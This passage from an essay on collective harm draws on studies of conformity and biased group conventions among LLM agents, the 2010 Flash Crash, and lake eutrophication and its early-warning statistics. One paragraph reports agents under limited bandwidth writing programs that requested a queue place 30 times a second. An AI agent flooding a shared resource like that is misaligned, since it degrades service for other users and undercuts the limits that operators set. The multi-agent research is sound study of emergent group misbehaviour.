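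The mathematics is convincing, but it describes an unusually simple group. There are only two opinions, every agent sees all the others, and agents have no memory and give no reasons. The researchers also turned the models' reasoning off or to its lowest setting. Different wordings of the prompt left the S-shape intact but changed *β* and *h* enough to move some pairs across the boundary. Memory and local contact may make a large difference. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, studied a security task where agents met in pairs and remembered five encounters. They found that groups drifted back once outside pressure ended, and estimated a loop gain below 1.

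De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as models improve, because larger models conformed more than smaller ones from the same family. Their evidence comes from three model families, and the effect was strong in only one. The models also answered without much reasoning, so it is hard to apply the results to current agents, which usually reason before they act.

"Aligned" here means only that a group follows its default. The individual standard rules out almost nothing, since it permits either answer. The experiment is good evidence that populations of AI agents can have alternative stable states, but someone would still have to find a case where one of those states does harm.

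The models' conformity limits the kinds of runaway feedback we should expect. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) measured how far agents move their stated opinions towards a neighbour's and found no leading model that spontaneously moves away. Left to themselves, groups of such agents should therefore drift into agreement rather than split into hostile camps.

### How group size changes the outcome

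*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which no agent sees the whole group or is told in its prompt that one exists. Two randomly chosen agents each name one of two words without knowing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. They then see each other's choice, and each agent remembers its last five encounters.

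Running thousands of copies of a model this way would be very expensive. But with two words and at most five remembered encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 possible memories, including the empty one. The researchers therefore recorded how likely each model was to produce each word given each memory, and used those probabilities to simulate the agents. Smaller experiments with the models themselves gave closely matching results.

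They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B on eleven pairs of words known to bring out social biases, with 1,000 runs of 24 agents for each combination of model and word pair. Some groups exaggerated a preference that a single agent already had, others developed a preference where a single agent had none, and a few reversed a single agent's preference. For example, a lone Llama agent favours "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tend to settle on "gay". Given "her" and "his", all four models start with nearly the same tendencies, yet QwQ and Phi groups converge on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups converge on "his".

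GPT-4o has no clear initial preference between "White" and "African". Among groups that reached agreement, the share that settled on "African" rose from 59.9 per cent with 3 agents to 72.0 per cent with 10, 98.1 per cent with 100 and practically 100 per cent with 1,000. A test using only groups of three would show a split not far from even.

Chance explains much of the change. If each agent's first word is a coin toss, the share that says "African" typically differs from one half by 29 percentage points in a group of 3, but by only 1.6 points in a group of 1,000. Early luck therefore usually decides the outcome in the small group, while in the large one it averages out and a slight but steady bias towards one word has time to take effect. The group size at which the result becomes certain ranges from 2 agents for Llama with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White".

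Neutral agents can still pull a population toward one option, because an agent that is neutral with an empty memory may not stay neutral once it has seen something. For example, it might switch to "African" after hearing it three times out of five, but need to hear "White" four times before switching back. Testing the agent with an empty memory would not reveal this difference.

This complicates the claim that tests of single agents cannot predict what a group will do. Flint and colleagues predicted group behavior from single agents, but only because they knew the rules of the game and had recorded an agent's reaction to everything the others could do to it. In a game with two words, that takes 1,365 measurements. No such list is possible for a coding agent that reads other agents' messages, so testing the group itself is probably easier.

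The game also rewards agreement, so the groups should be expected to agree. The interesting result is which word they choose. Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a gap between individual and collective preferences, not a conflict with human values. A large group's choice also may not be secure. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) finds that the size of the minority needed to overturn a convention depends on the two words involved, which of them is already established, and the size of the group.

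### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Many people still cite this Flash Crash as the standard example of ordinary trading programs together doing enormous damage. It is a useful test case because investigators had far better records than exist for most groups of AI agents, and later evidence still changed the explanation.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account by the two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. Its program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

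That rule creates a loop, because the program's sales add to the volume that determines its next sales. If each contract it sells counts as one trade, the gain is only 0.09 and the feedback has little effect. The loop runs away only if each contract sets off more than eleven trades in total, which could happen if fast traders kept reselling the contracts to one another. During the crash, trading volume per minute was nearly eight times its earlier level. That increase alone doesn't establish that the gain exceeded 1, since other traders had their own reasons to sell, but it did make the program sell much faster than its users probably expected.

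Kirilenko and colleagues used trading records that identified every account. They conclude that high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second, made the crash worse but did not cause it. When prices started to fall, these programs took the last remaining buy orders at each price before slower traders could, which pushed the price down further.

Caution created a second feedback loop. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), an SEC official's account of the investigation, describes interviews with firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares. Prices were moving so fast that the firms' systems hit internal limits on risk and losses, and some firms suspected that their data were wrong. Many decided it was safer to trade less or stop. With fewer buyers, prices fell faster, which gave the remaining firms more reason to stop. Shares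 in Procter & Gamble were down 23 per cent at one point, and too few people wanted to buy them even at that price. They fell further, to 36 per cent down, then rose by more than 25 per cent in the next five minutes.

Trading firms that stop trading when they no longer trust their data are a clear example of acceptable behaviour that adds up to harm. Each firm is doing what any risk manager would want.

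In the E-mini market, the exchange broke the loop by pausing trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. The price had fallen 5.1 per cent in the 13 minutes before the pause, and it rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend such short pauses, followed by a coordinated reopening. Berman adds that firms' separate pauses were part of the problem because they happened at different times.

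The official findings came out on September 30, 2010. The next day, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) summed them up in *Crash Cart* by saying "there was no one culprit". WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* quotes an analyst who went further, saying "there was no market manipulation."

In 2015 the authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in the United Kingdom, with spoofing, which means misleading others about supply and demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted running a spoofing program for more than four hours on the day of the 2010 flash crash. The program changed its orders over 81,000 times, and those orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders in the E-mini market. The court found that this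 contributed to the extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers.

It is less clear how much Sarao mattered. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40 p.m. New York time, just as the steepest part of the fall began, so they cannot have been pushing the price down during the worst five minutes, though they may well have scared off buyers before that. The court found that he contributed to the crash, which is a much weaker claim than saying it would not have happened without him.

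The reason the first inquiry missed him is more worrying for anyone who investigates a population of agents. James Moser, who oversaw the inquiry's report as the CFTC's acting chief economist, told Treasury & Risk (*Trading abuses go unpunished*, 2015) that the investigators had every order from the exchange but did not look for spoofing because they weren't considering it. The inference that there was "no one culprit" came from a search that had not covered the relevant offence. Similarly, a claim that every AI agent in a group behaved acceptably is reliable only for the violations that someone checked for.

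The crash fails the first condition of the working definition if Sarao belongs to the population. An investigator could leave him out and treat his orders as an outside disturbance, like the fire that destroyed half the servers. The length of the horizon would still matter, because E-mini prices were nearly back to normal by 3:08 p.m. The remaining firms would also all have to meet the individual standard. Those that stopped trading out of caution probably would, but a program that sells $4.1 billion of contracts at any price, as fast as the market's volume allows, might not.

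## Eutrophication: how many permitted nutrient sources turn a lake

The Flash Crash was over in half an hour, but a lake can take decades to turn from clear to turbid, so ecologists have had time to measure each step and run experiments on whole lakes. The usual cause is eutrophication, the enrichment of water with nutrients, which often come from hundreds of sources that all stay within the law.

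### From the field to the lake bed

The main nutrients are phosphorus and nitrogen. UNDRR's *Eutrophication*, a reference page from the United Nations' disaster-risk office, traces them to sewage, fertiliser, manure, fish farms, food factories and paper mills, and to nitrogen oxides that settle on the water after fuel is burned. Much of this pollution is legal. In the United States, for example, a sewage plant needs a discharge permit, but the Clean Water Act exempts ordinary rainwater runoff from fields.

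Limits on concentration don't necessarily help either. Gilles Pinay, a biogeochemist interviewed in *Overloaded Ecosystems* (Fléchet, 2017), points out that Europe's maximum concentrations of nitrate and phosphorus were meant for drinking water. Some habitats suffer at a tenth of those levels.

Algae in the lake take up the nutrients in fairly fixed proportions, roughly 16 atoms of nitrogen for each atom of phosphorus. At those proportions, a kilogram of phosphorus is enough to grow a little over 100 kilograms of algae by dry weight.

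The algae then block the light. If clear water absorbs half the light in every metre, a plant rooted two metres down gets a quarter of the light at the surface. If algae cause the water to absorb half the light in every 40 centimetres, the plant gets only one thirty-second, which is too little for many species, and the plants die. According to *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001), submerged plants hold the sediment in place, take up nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that graze on algae. Once the plants are gone, waves and feeding fish stir up the mud, and the fish eat most of the grazers.

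Dead algae sink and decay, which uses oxygen. The algae grown from one kilogram of phosphorus need about 140 kilograms of oxygen to decay completely, which is the amount in nearly 13,000 cubic metres of cold water. In summer, a warm upper layer can cut the bottom water off from the air, so the oxygen there may run out.

The last step completes a feedback loop. Iron in the sediment binds phosphorus while oxygen is present but releases it when the oxygen is gone. Phosphorus from past years then returns to the water and feeds more algae. Schindler (2012) reports in *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes* that in some shallow lakes with little iron, 90 per cent of the summer's phosphorus can come from the sediment. The lake may therefore stay turbid for years after everyone upstream has reduced their nutrient discharges.

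### A lake in one equation

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, reduce this to a model with one variable, the phosphorus in the water. In scaled form it is

d*X*/d*t* = *a* − *bX* + *X*²/(1 + *X*²).

*X* is the phosphorus in the water, and *a* is the total load from outside the lake. The lake loses *bX* through its outlet and by burial. The last term is recycling from the sediment, which is negligible in clear water, then rises steeply and levels off at 1. *X* is scaled so that recycling is at half its maximum when *X* is 1.

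Suppose *b* is 0.55 and the load is 0.05. At *X* = 1 the right-hand side is 0.05 − 0.55 + 0.5, or zero, so the phosphorus stays where it is. It also stays put at 0.11, where the water is clear. A third balance, at 0.79, is the ridge between them, because any small deviation from it grows. Here is what happens at other loads:

| Load *a* | Clear state | Ridge | Turbid state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
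| 0.04 | 0.09 | – | – |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 1.12 |
| 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 1.26 |
| 0.09 | – | – | 1.32 |

The clear state vanishes at a load of about 0.083 and returns only below about 0.047.

If the load comes from identical farms that each add 0.001, the lake can stay clear with 83 farms but not with 84, even though the 84th adds no more than any other. Once the lake is turbid, it clears only if the number of farms falls to 47 or fewer. One more farm raises the phosphorus over four times as much when there are 80 farms as when there are 40, because the loop gain is higher nearer the tipping point. The loop gain is the amount of phosphorus that an extra unit in the water brings back from the sediment before the lake gets rid of that unit. It is 0.31 at 40 farms, 0.84 at 80 farms and 1 at the tipping point.

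The model also gives some idea of the delay. Suppose the time unit is a year and ten farms open beside a clear lake that already has 80. With 90 farms, only the turbid state remains, but phosphorus takes about 44 years to reach 1. Closing the ten new farms within the first 22 years would be enough to keep the lake clear. After that, phosphorus is above the ridge for 80 farms and keeps rising even if all ten close.

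Recovery is just as slow. Suppose two turbid lakes both have phosphorus at 1.26, and their loads are cut to 0.04 and 0.05. Ten years later their phosphorus levels are 1.04 and 1.10, and a manager could hardly tell the lakes apart, though only the first will ever clear.

Whether any of this happens depends on *b*. Recycling rises by at most about 0.65 per unit of phosphorus, so if *b* is larger, losses always grow faster than recycling. Each load then has a single resting level, and the lake changes smoothly in both directions. If *b* is between 0.5 and 0.65, the lake is hysteretic. If *b* is below 0.5, cutting the load alone can't reverse the change, because at *X* = 1 recycling adds 0.5 and the lake loses less than that, so phosphorus can't fall below 1 even if the load is zero.

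Carpenter and colleagues used the model to calculate how much pollution would be economically best, weighing polluters' profits against the value of clean water. They found that this amount is usually lower when the weather varies, policies take effect late or the lake's parameters are uncertain. They recommend setting targets below those from the simple calculation because all three conditions are normal.

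### Experiments on whole lakes

Around 1970 it was still unclear which nutrient to control. Adding carbon to bottles of lake water could make algae grow, and some people took this as proof that removing phosphorus would not help. In 1973 David Schindler's group divided Lake 226, in the Experimental Lakes Area of Ontario, in half with a plastic curtain. They added nitrogen and carbon to both halves and phosphorus only to the northeastern one. By September that half was green with algae and the other was still clear.

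Schindler writes that the curtain leaked several times and that a forest fire in the catchment added more phosphorus, so comparisons over several years are unreliable. But both problems would have made the halves more alike, so they can't explain the contrast in the first summer.

Schindler's group also tested the result in nearby Lake 304 by taking phosphorus away. They added phosphorus, nitrogen and carbon for two years, and algae bloomed. For the next two years they left out only the phosphorus, and the algae fell nearly to their old level. When they added phosphorus again, the bloom returned. In Lake 227 they added nitrogen and phosphorus for 21 years and then phosphorus alone for 22, and the algae did not decline. Some cyanobacteria can take nitrogen from the air, and the lake recycled nitrogen they had fixed in earlier years.

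Schindler concludes that reducing phosphorus is the only method with a record of success in lakes. Others want to control nitrogen too, particularly in coastal seas. For the Baltic, he cites estimates of 3.1 billion euros to control both nutrients and at most 0.43 billion for phosphorus alone. Schindler is a party to this dispute, but he fairly objects that much of the opposing evidence comes from small containers, in studies that lasted seven days on average. Such experiments leave out the air, the sediment and the slow changes in species that determine how a lake behaves over decades.

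The fertilised lakes in Ontario recovered quickly once the phosphorus additions stopped, as lakes with a high *b* do, but Shagawa Lake in Minnesota did not. Meyers, in an entry for a database of ecological thresholds, reports that a new treatment plant cut the phosphorus entering the lake from outside by 80 per cent in 1973. In 1981 the lake still had water without oxygen, because the sediment kept releasing phosphorus. Eight years is too short to tell whether the lake would have stayed in that state or was recovering slowly.

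### Lake Washington and Lake Erie

Lake Washington, next to Seattle, received treated sewage from about ten plants in the early 1960s. Treatment removed most of the organic waste but left much of the phosphorus. Between 1963 and 1968 the region built pipes to carry the sewage to Puget Sound instead. Before the diversion, a white disc lowered into the lake in summer disappeared at about one metre. By the early 1970s it was visible down to about three metres, and phosphorus had dropped from around 65 micrograms per litre to about 20.

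Schindler calls this strong hysteresis, but he uses the word more loosely than it is used here. Algae in Lake Washington declined over several years in proportion to phosphorus. This is a delay, and it can be explained without a second stable state. Nor did the phosphorus load have to fall far below the level at which the lake first turned green. The case is good evidence that removing the source can work, although it helped that there were few enough sources to connect to a pipe.

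Lake Erie had similar success at first. Canada and the United States agreed in 1972 to clean up the Great Lakes. Better sewage treatment and limits on phosphate in detergents cut Erie's phosphorus load from over 20,000 tonnes a year to around the target of 11,000 in the 1980s. The blooms shrank, but they came back from the mid-1990s, and the 2011 bloom was the largest on record at the time. Schindler's 2012 list of recovered lakes still includes Erie.

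Regulators had set a target for total phosphorus, without separating out the dissolved part that algae can use at once. The total load stayed close to the target, but the dissolved part rose, and most of it came from farmland along the Maumee River in the lake's western basin. Fléchet describes a similar sequence worldwide, with a first crisis in the 1970s that eased after phosphates in detergents were cut and then banned, and a second since about 2000 from more scattered sources.

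On August 2, 2014, the city of Toledo told more than 400,000 people not to drink their tap water. Tests had found microcystin, a liver toxin that some cyanobacteria produce. Boiling the water would have concentrated the toxin. The notice lasted more than two days. That year's cyanobacterial bloom was smaller than the one in 2011, but it lay over the city's water intake.

If we treat farms as the agents, Lake Erie comes close to meeting the working definition of collective-level pathology. The harm lasted, most farmers were within the law, and they could lawfully have used less fertiliser or applied it differently. The lake's relapse followed a renewed rise in usable phosphorus, so it isn't evidence that the lake has two stable states.

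Soil can delay recovery even longer than sediment. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Study shows eutrophic lakes may not recover for a millennium* quotes Carpenter saying this kind of eutrophication "is not reversible unless there are substantial changes in soil management." Pinay says soils take several decades to process nitrogen from fertiliser, whereas researchers used to assume three or four years.

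### Do lakes have two stable states?

Scheffer claims that a shallow lake with a moderate amount of nutrients can be either clear and full of plants or turbid and full of algae, and that each state maintains itself. Lake Scientist's *Research Summary* reports that researchers have repeatedly shown this in small lakes, such as Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands and English gravel pits. The case is weaker for large lakes because bigger waves tear up the plants. A detailed computer model in *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes* has two states at any phosphorus load between 1.3 and 3.7 milligrams per square metre per day. Managers have also cleared lakes by removing fish and leaving the nutrients alone, which looks like a shift from one self-maintaining state to the other.

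Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, using 2,986 summer averages from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the United States. In data from single summers, the amount of algae, measured by the pigment chlorophyll-a, varies widely at any given level of phosphorus. That scatter could come from two states or just from differences between years, so they averaged each lake over up to five years. If there are two states, the averages should separate into two groups, and a single line should fit them no better than it fit the single-summer data. If there is only one state, the differences between years should average out and the fit should improve.

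In the 99 lakes with enough data, phosphorus explained about 70 per cent of the variation in chlorophyll in single years, rising to 83 per cent over five years. Neither the chlorophyll values nor the errors of the fitted line fell into two groups. Davidson and colleagues had first confirmed that their tests for two groups could distinguish simulated lakes with two states from those without. They point out that lakes cleared by removing fish usually become turbid again within five to ten years unless nutrients fall too, so the clear state wasn't stable.

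This is strong evidence against Scheffer's version as a general rule for shallow lakes, but it has some gaps. The researchers had five-year averages for only 27 lakes in the middle range of nutrients, where two states are most likely. In *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023), co-author Daniel Graeber limits the conclusion to temperate zones.

I think the result is also less informative about the 1999 model than it may seem, though the paper was not intended to make that comparison.

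Davidson and colleagues compare algae with the phosphorus in the water. In the model, the two states receive the same phosphorus load from outside but differ in how much phosphorus is in the water. A turbid lake with much phosphorus and many algae would therefore lie on the same line relating algae to phosphorus as a clear lake with little of either. Only the search for two groups among the chlorophyll values is relevant to the model, and differences between lakes could make those groups harder to distinguish.

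Doubts about tipping points extend well beyond lakes. Hillebrand and colleagues (2020), in *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data*, combined 36 meta-analyses covering 4,601 measured effects of pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. In 23 of the 36, the response changed as the pressure rose. Only three showed a pattern consistent with a threshold, and none showed two separate groups of responses. But in simulated data that contained thresholds, moderate noise was enough to hide them. The researchers conclude that undetectable thresholds are a poor basis for policy.

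Lade and colleagues (2021) replied that pooling many ecosystems with different thresholds is bound to blur those thresholds, and that individual cases remain well documented. They also think it is useful to know about a threshold even if it is uncertain. In experiments, fishers in Colombia avoided a threshold simply because they knew it existed. *Special feature*, an overview of research on long-term records, adds that sediments preserve several past reorganisations of ecosystems that short studies would miss.

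Hillebrand later worked with researchers from the other side to find out why the argument had stalled. Their paper, *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* (Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues, 2022), distinguishes showing that something can happen from finding out how often it does. A few convincing lakes are enough to show that it can happen, but finding out how often takes all the relevant studies, including those with unremarkable results, which journals tend to reject. Both camps can therefore be right about their own evidence.

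Proving that a single lake has multiple stable states would be difficult. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (Paige, Patterson and Hastings, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers hold all conditions constant, start the system from different points and check whether it settles into different lasting states. To show hysteresis, they would also have to raise and lower the pressure and find that the system returns along a different path. This is rarely feasible for an ecosystem, and Paige and colleagues regard the debate about lakes as open. The feedbacks are hardly in doubt, and Davidson and colleagues accept them. The disagreement is over whether they are strong enough to keep a lake in one state permanently.

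UNDRR states that no universal set of numeric limits exists for eutrophication and that even the precise definition is unsettled. It recommends combining chlorophyll, oxygen and nutrient measurements with knowledge of the particular lake. This may be because lakes differ in how much load they can tolerate. In the model, if *b* is 0.60 instead of 0.55, the clear state survives up to a load of about 0.102, so the same 90 farms could make one lake eutrophic and leave a neighbouring lake clear.

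### What carries over to agents

Like the lake, the overloaded service from the first example carries a load made up of many permitted inputs, and the effect of adding one more depends on how many there are already. Refused requests also wait and return, as phosphorus does from the sediment. Once the backlog had passed 12,000, stopping all new requests no longer helped, which corresponds to a lake with *b* below 0.5. Discarding the backlog corresponds to dredging the mud, though it is much easier. Other accumulated problems, such as errors that agents have written into documents other agents rely on, could be harder to clean up than a backlog of requests.

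An hour-long trial with a few agents misses effects that build up slowly, as does a week-long experiment in a bottle. These delays vary widely. Managers of the lake with ten new farms had 22 years to reverse the decision, while the service went from a surge to no answers at all in six minutes.

Agents also adapt, and they do so faster than the algae in a lake. An algal community adapts to a nitrogen shortage as other species take over, which takes weeks or longer. When Anthropic's agents faced limited bandwidth, they soon wrote programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. A limit that would work on today's behaviour may therefore change that behaviour, and a model with a fixed *a* and *b* will not represent the change.

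An operator, however, can change every copy of an agent at once. Seattle needed five years to reroute its sewage, but a company could correct the retry rule of a thousand agents with one update, if it owns them all. Researchers can also run the experiment that Paige and colleagues describe. De Marzo and colleagues came close when they started identical groups from different majorities, then added stubborn agents and removed them. In that respect, the evidence for two stable states is better for these very simple groups of agents than for most lakes.

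Uniformity can also remove the warning signs before a collapse. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) describes a bundle of fibres under a growing weight, where each fibre that breaks passes its share of the load to the rest. If the fibres differ moderately in strength, small cascades of breaks come first and get larger as collapse approaches. If all the fibres are equally strong, the first few breaks can bring down the whole bundle without these earlier cascades. A thousand copies of an agent with the same time limit and retry rule are more like the bundle of equally strong fibres.

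## Early-warning indicators and the whole-lake tests

A bundle of unequal fibres has small breaks before it collapses. A lake near a tipping point may give a less visible sign by taking longer to recover from ordinary disturbances such as storms. Ecologists call this critical slowing down. An early-warning indicator is a statistic meant to detect it, usually the variance or autocorrelation of a series of measurements. Such indicators are attractive because they don't require locating the tipping point, which Batt, Eason and Garmestani (2019) describe in *Time scale of resilience loss* as difficult to estimate from data.

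### Why recovery slows

A graph can show how phosphorus in a lake changes, with the amount of phosphorus on the horizontal axis and its rate of change on the vertical axis. The curve is above zero where phosphorus is rising and below zero where it is falling. It crosses zero downward at the clear state, so the lake returns to that state after a small increase or decrease in phosphorus. The lake returns faster if the crossing is steeper. Further right, the curve reaches a low point and then rises through zero at the ridge.

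More load from outside raises the whole curve. The dip gets shallower, the clear state and the ridge move closer together, and the curve crosses zero less steeply at the clear state. At the tipping point, the bottom of the dip just touches zero. The curve is level there, so almost nothing pulls the lake back after a small disturbance.

If the slope at the clear state is −λ, a small disturbance shrinks to 37 per cent of its size in a time of 1/λ, which *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) calls the characteristic return time. In the phosphorus model with identical farms, the return time is 2.6 years with 40 farms and about 11 years with 80.

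Much of the slowdown happens close to the tipping point. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) shows that variance near this kind of tipping point grows with the inverse square root of the remaining distance. A lake's variance therefore doubles only after the lake has covered three-quarters of that distance.

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes list two types of collapse that occur without such warning. A large shock can throw a system over the ridge while it is still far from the tipping point, as the larger surge did to the overloaded service. The pressure can also change faster than the system can adjust.

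Another problem is that the simplified version of the service used earlier answers every request as long as arrivals stay below 6,000 a minute, so it clears a small surge within a minute whether steady demand is 3,000 or 5,900. Its recovery curve has a sharp corner where the lake's bends smoothly, so small disturbances give no warning until they reach the corner. Real queues may be more informative because they lengthen gradually as demand nears capacity.

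### Variance and autocorrelation

Nobody can keep hitting a lake to see how fast it recovers, but weather does so all the time. The simplest model of a system under constant small shocks is

*x*(*t*+1) = *αx*(*t*) + noise,

where *x*(*t*) is the deviation from the resting level on day *t* and *α* is the fraction of it that survives to the next day. The noise is a fresh random shock each day, with a mean of zero and a variance of *σ*². Slower recovery means a larger *α*, and *α* reaches 1 at the tipping point.

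Suppose the variance of *x* has settled at *V*. The surviving part of yesterday's deviation contributes *α*²*V* and today's shock contributes *σ*², so *V* = *α*²*V* + *σ*². Solving for *V* gives

*V* = *σ*²/(1 − *α*²).

The lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each value and the next, is simply *α*.

| *α* | What is left of a disturbance of 100 after five days | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
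| 0.5 | 3 | 1.33*σ*² |
| 0.7 | 17 | 1.96*σ*² |
| 0.9 | 59 | 5.26*σ*² |
| 0.99 | 95 | 50.3*σ*² |

The variance roughly quadruples as *α* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the shocks are no larger, because old shocks last longer and new ones add to them.

The variance also rises if the shocks get larger. If they double in size while *α* stays at 0.5, the variance goes to 5.33*σ*², almost the same as for *α* = 0.9 with the original shocks. A stormy summer can therefore look like an approaching collapse. Autocorrelation isn't affected by the size of the shocks, but it rises if they come in spells, such as a wet fortnight followed by a dry one, so researchers usually compute both.

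### Computing the indicators

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Measure something that responds to disturbances, at regular intervals shorter than the recovery time.
2. Subtract the trend and any regular cycle.
3. Compute the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation over a window, such as the last 28 days, then move the window forward by a day and repeat.
4. Test whether the indicators rise over time, often with a statistic called Kendall's tau.
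5. Compare the rise with what happens in an undisturbed reference system, or in many simulated series that have no tipping point.

The second step matters because a trend can produce a false warning. If chlorophyll rises by the same amount every day for a month, each value resembles the one before it and autocorrelation comes out close to 1, even if the lake still recovers from disturbances as quickly as before. Batt and colleagues took logarithms of their readings and then removed a straight line and a 24-hour cycle. Removing a very flexible trend line would take out too much, because such a line follows the slow fluctuations that the indicator should detect.

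A longer window gives more precise estimates but is slower to register a change. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tried windows of 14 to 42 days on daily data. Results were noisy below about 20 days and similar above 21, so they chose 28. Even with 28 daily values, the standard error is about 0.16 when the true *α* is 0.5, so an estimate from a single window is hardly enough to distinguish 0.5 from 0.7.

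The sampling interval strongly affects *α*. In the simple model, an *α* of 0.5 between daily readings corresponds to 0.998 between readings five minutes apart and 0.008 between weekly ones. If the daily value rises to 0.9, the other two become 0.9996 and 0.48. Interpreting a value of *α* therefore requires knowing the interval. The direction of change seems to depend less on the interval. Batt and colleagues analysed a simulated lake and a real one at a range of intervals and found that autocorrelation followed a similar course at each.

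Researchers also have to choose what to measure. Batt and Carpenter used automated sensors to measure oxygen, acidity and chlorophyll in a lake undergoing an induced change, and found thresholds in only some of the variables.

Kendall's tau is the share of all pairs of dates in which the indicator rose minus the share in which it fell. For the values 1, 3, 2, 4, five of the six pairs rise and one falls, so tau is 0.67. A steady rise gives a tau of 1. Consecutive 28-day windows share 27 of their values, so the indicator drifts slowly and can rise for long periods by chance. The standard significance tables for tau are valid only for independent values and would greatly overstate the significance of a rise here, so researchers need to use the simulated series in step 5 instead.

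Masuda also criticizes tau because it has no agreed alarm threshold, does not indicate how far away the tipping point is, and can be close to 1 when the noise is simply growing and no tipping point is near. As the pressure increases, his alternative fits the variance with both a straight line and a curve that rises to infinity at some future point. It raises an alarm if the curve fits clearly better three times in a row, and forecasts the tipping point at the place where the curve reaches infinity.

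In 100 simulated runs of a system that tips at a pressure of about 3.08, this method raised the alarm in time in every run, but the earliest alarms came with the least accurate forecasts. When the alarm came before the pressure reached 2.4, the method's estimate of the tipping point was much too early.

### Predators in Peter Lake

The best-known field test took place in Peter Lake and Paul Lake, in Michigan's Upper Peninsula. They were a single hourglass-shaped lake until researchers built an earthen dike across its narrow middle. The two lakes have the same weather, and Paul, which drains into Peter, serves as the reference.

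Carpenter and colleagues set out to change Peter's food web. In early 2008 it held only about 39 adult largemouth bass and was full of small fish that eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. Paul had 200 to 330 adult bass and few small fish. The researchers added 12 bass to Peter in July 2008 and 15 more on each of two days in summer 2009. They expected the bass to eat the small fish or scare them into the shallows. They predicted that larger zooplankton would then spread through the open water, and that the amount of algae would fluctuate before settling into a pattern like Paul's.

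That is roughly what happened. The bass produced nearly 1,300 young in 2009. Small fish declined, and the average length of the water flea *Daphnia* grew from about 0.8 to 1 millimetre. By mid-August 2010, the two lakes had similar levels of small fish, zooplankton and chlorophyll.

The warnings appeared in chlorophyll levels, which the team measured daily by hand and every five minutes with sensors. In Peter Lake, the variance was high for most of 2009 and into 2010. The return rate, 1 − *α*, was close to zero for most of July 2009 and again until late July 2010. Paul Lake showed nothing comparable. In each of the three years before the experiment, Peter's chlorophyll had varied less than Paul's, relative to the mean, so Peter was not the more variable lake to start with.

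The paper reports a lead time of more than a year, from July 2009 to August 2010, but this is the lead over the end of the change, which had begun earlier. Peter Lake had already received 27 extra bass by July 2009, and Carpenter and colleagues write that the warnings appeared while the transition was underway. They did not try to reverse the transition. They computed the indicators from daily values without first removing a trend. Chlorophyll was swinging widely when the warnings appeared, so the swings may explain part of the high autocorrelation.

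The paper does address another kind of false signal. Ordinary linear processes can produce bursts of variance without a tipping point, so the team fitted linear models to each lake's chlorophyll data and compared the residuals, the variation the models left unexplained, with 10,000 random shufflings to see whether any pattern remained. For Peter the p-value was 0.011, which is good evidence of something nonlinear. For Paul it was 0.184, which doesn't rule out a pattern the test failed to detect. Because the test detects nonlinearity in general, it supports the claim that Peter's food web went through a regime shift but can't show that slower recovery caused the signals.

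The experiment is much stronger because the team modelled the lake beforehand and predicted that warnings would appear from the first addition of bass onwards, rather than searching old data for a statistic that happened to rise.

### Stopping a bloom

The bass experiment changed the predators in a lake. Later experiments in the same lakes added nutrients and tried to predict cyanobacteria blooms, which are much closer to what worries lake managers. The first question was whether a warning would come early enough to act on.

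In 2015 a team led by Michael Pace fertilised Peter Lake with nitrogen and phosphorus, left Paul Lake unfertilised, and fertilised a third lake throughout. The team had set thresholds for the indicators in advance, and it stopped adding nutrients to Peter Lake once the indicators crossed them. According to the main account, *Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017), algal pigments, oxygen and pH then fell quickly to levels like those in Paul Lake, while a large bloom developed in the third lake. In a University of Virginia statement, Pace said the warning came more than two weeks before the bloom.

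*Long-term studies and reproducibility* (Pace, Carpenter and Wilkinson, 2019) lists every enrichment of Peter Lake. In 2015 the lake received 3 milligrams of phosphorus per square metre per day, ten times the natural supply, for 28 days in June. The University of Virginia describes this as gradual, and phosphorus did accumulate day by day, but the daily load jumped to its full value at the start. The theory of critical slowing down assumes that the pressure rises slowly while the system stays near its resting level. A tenfold jump is a rather different test, and an easier one if the only question is whether algae respond.

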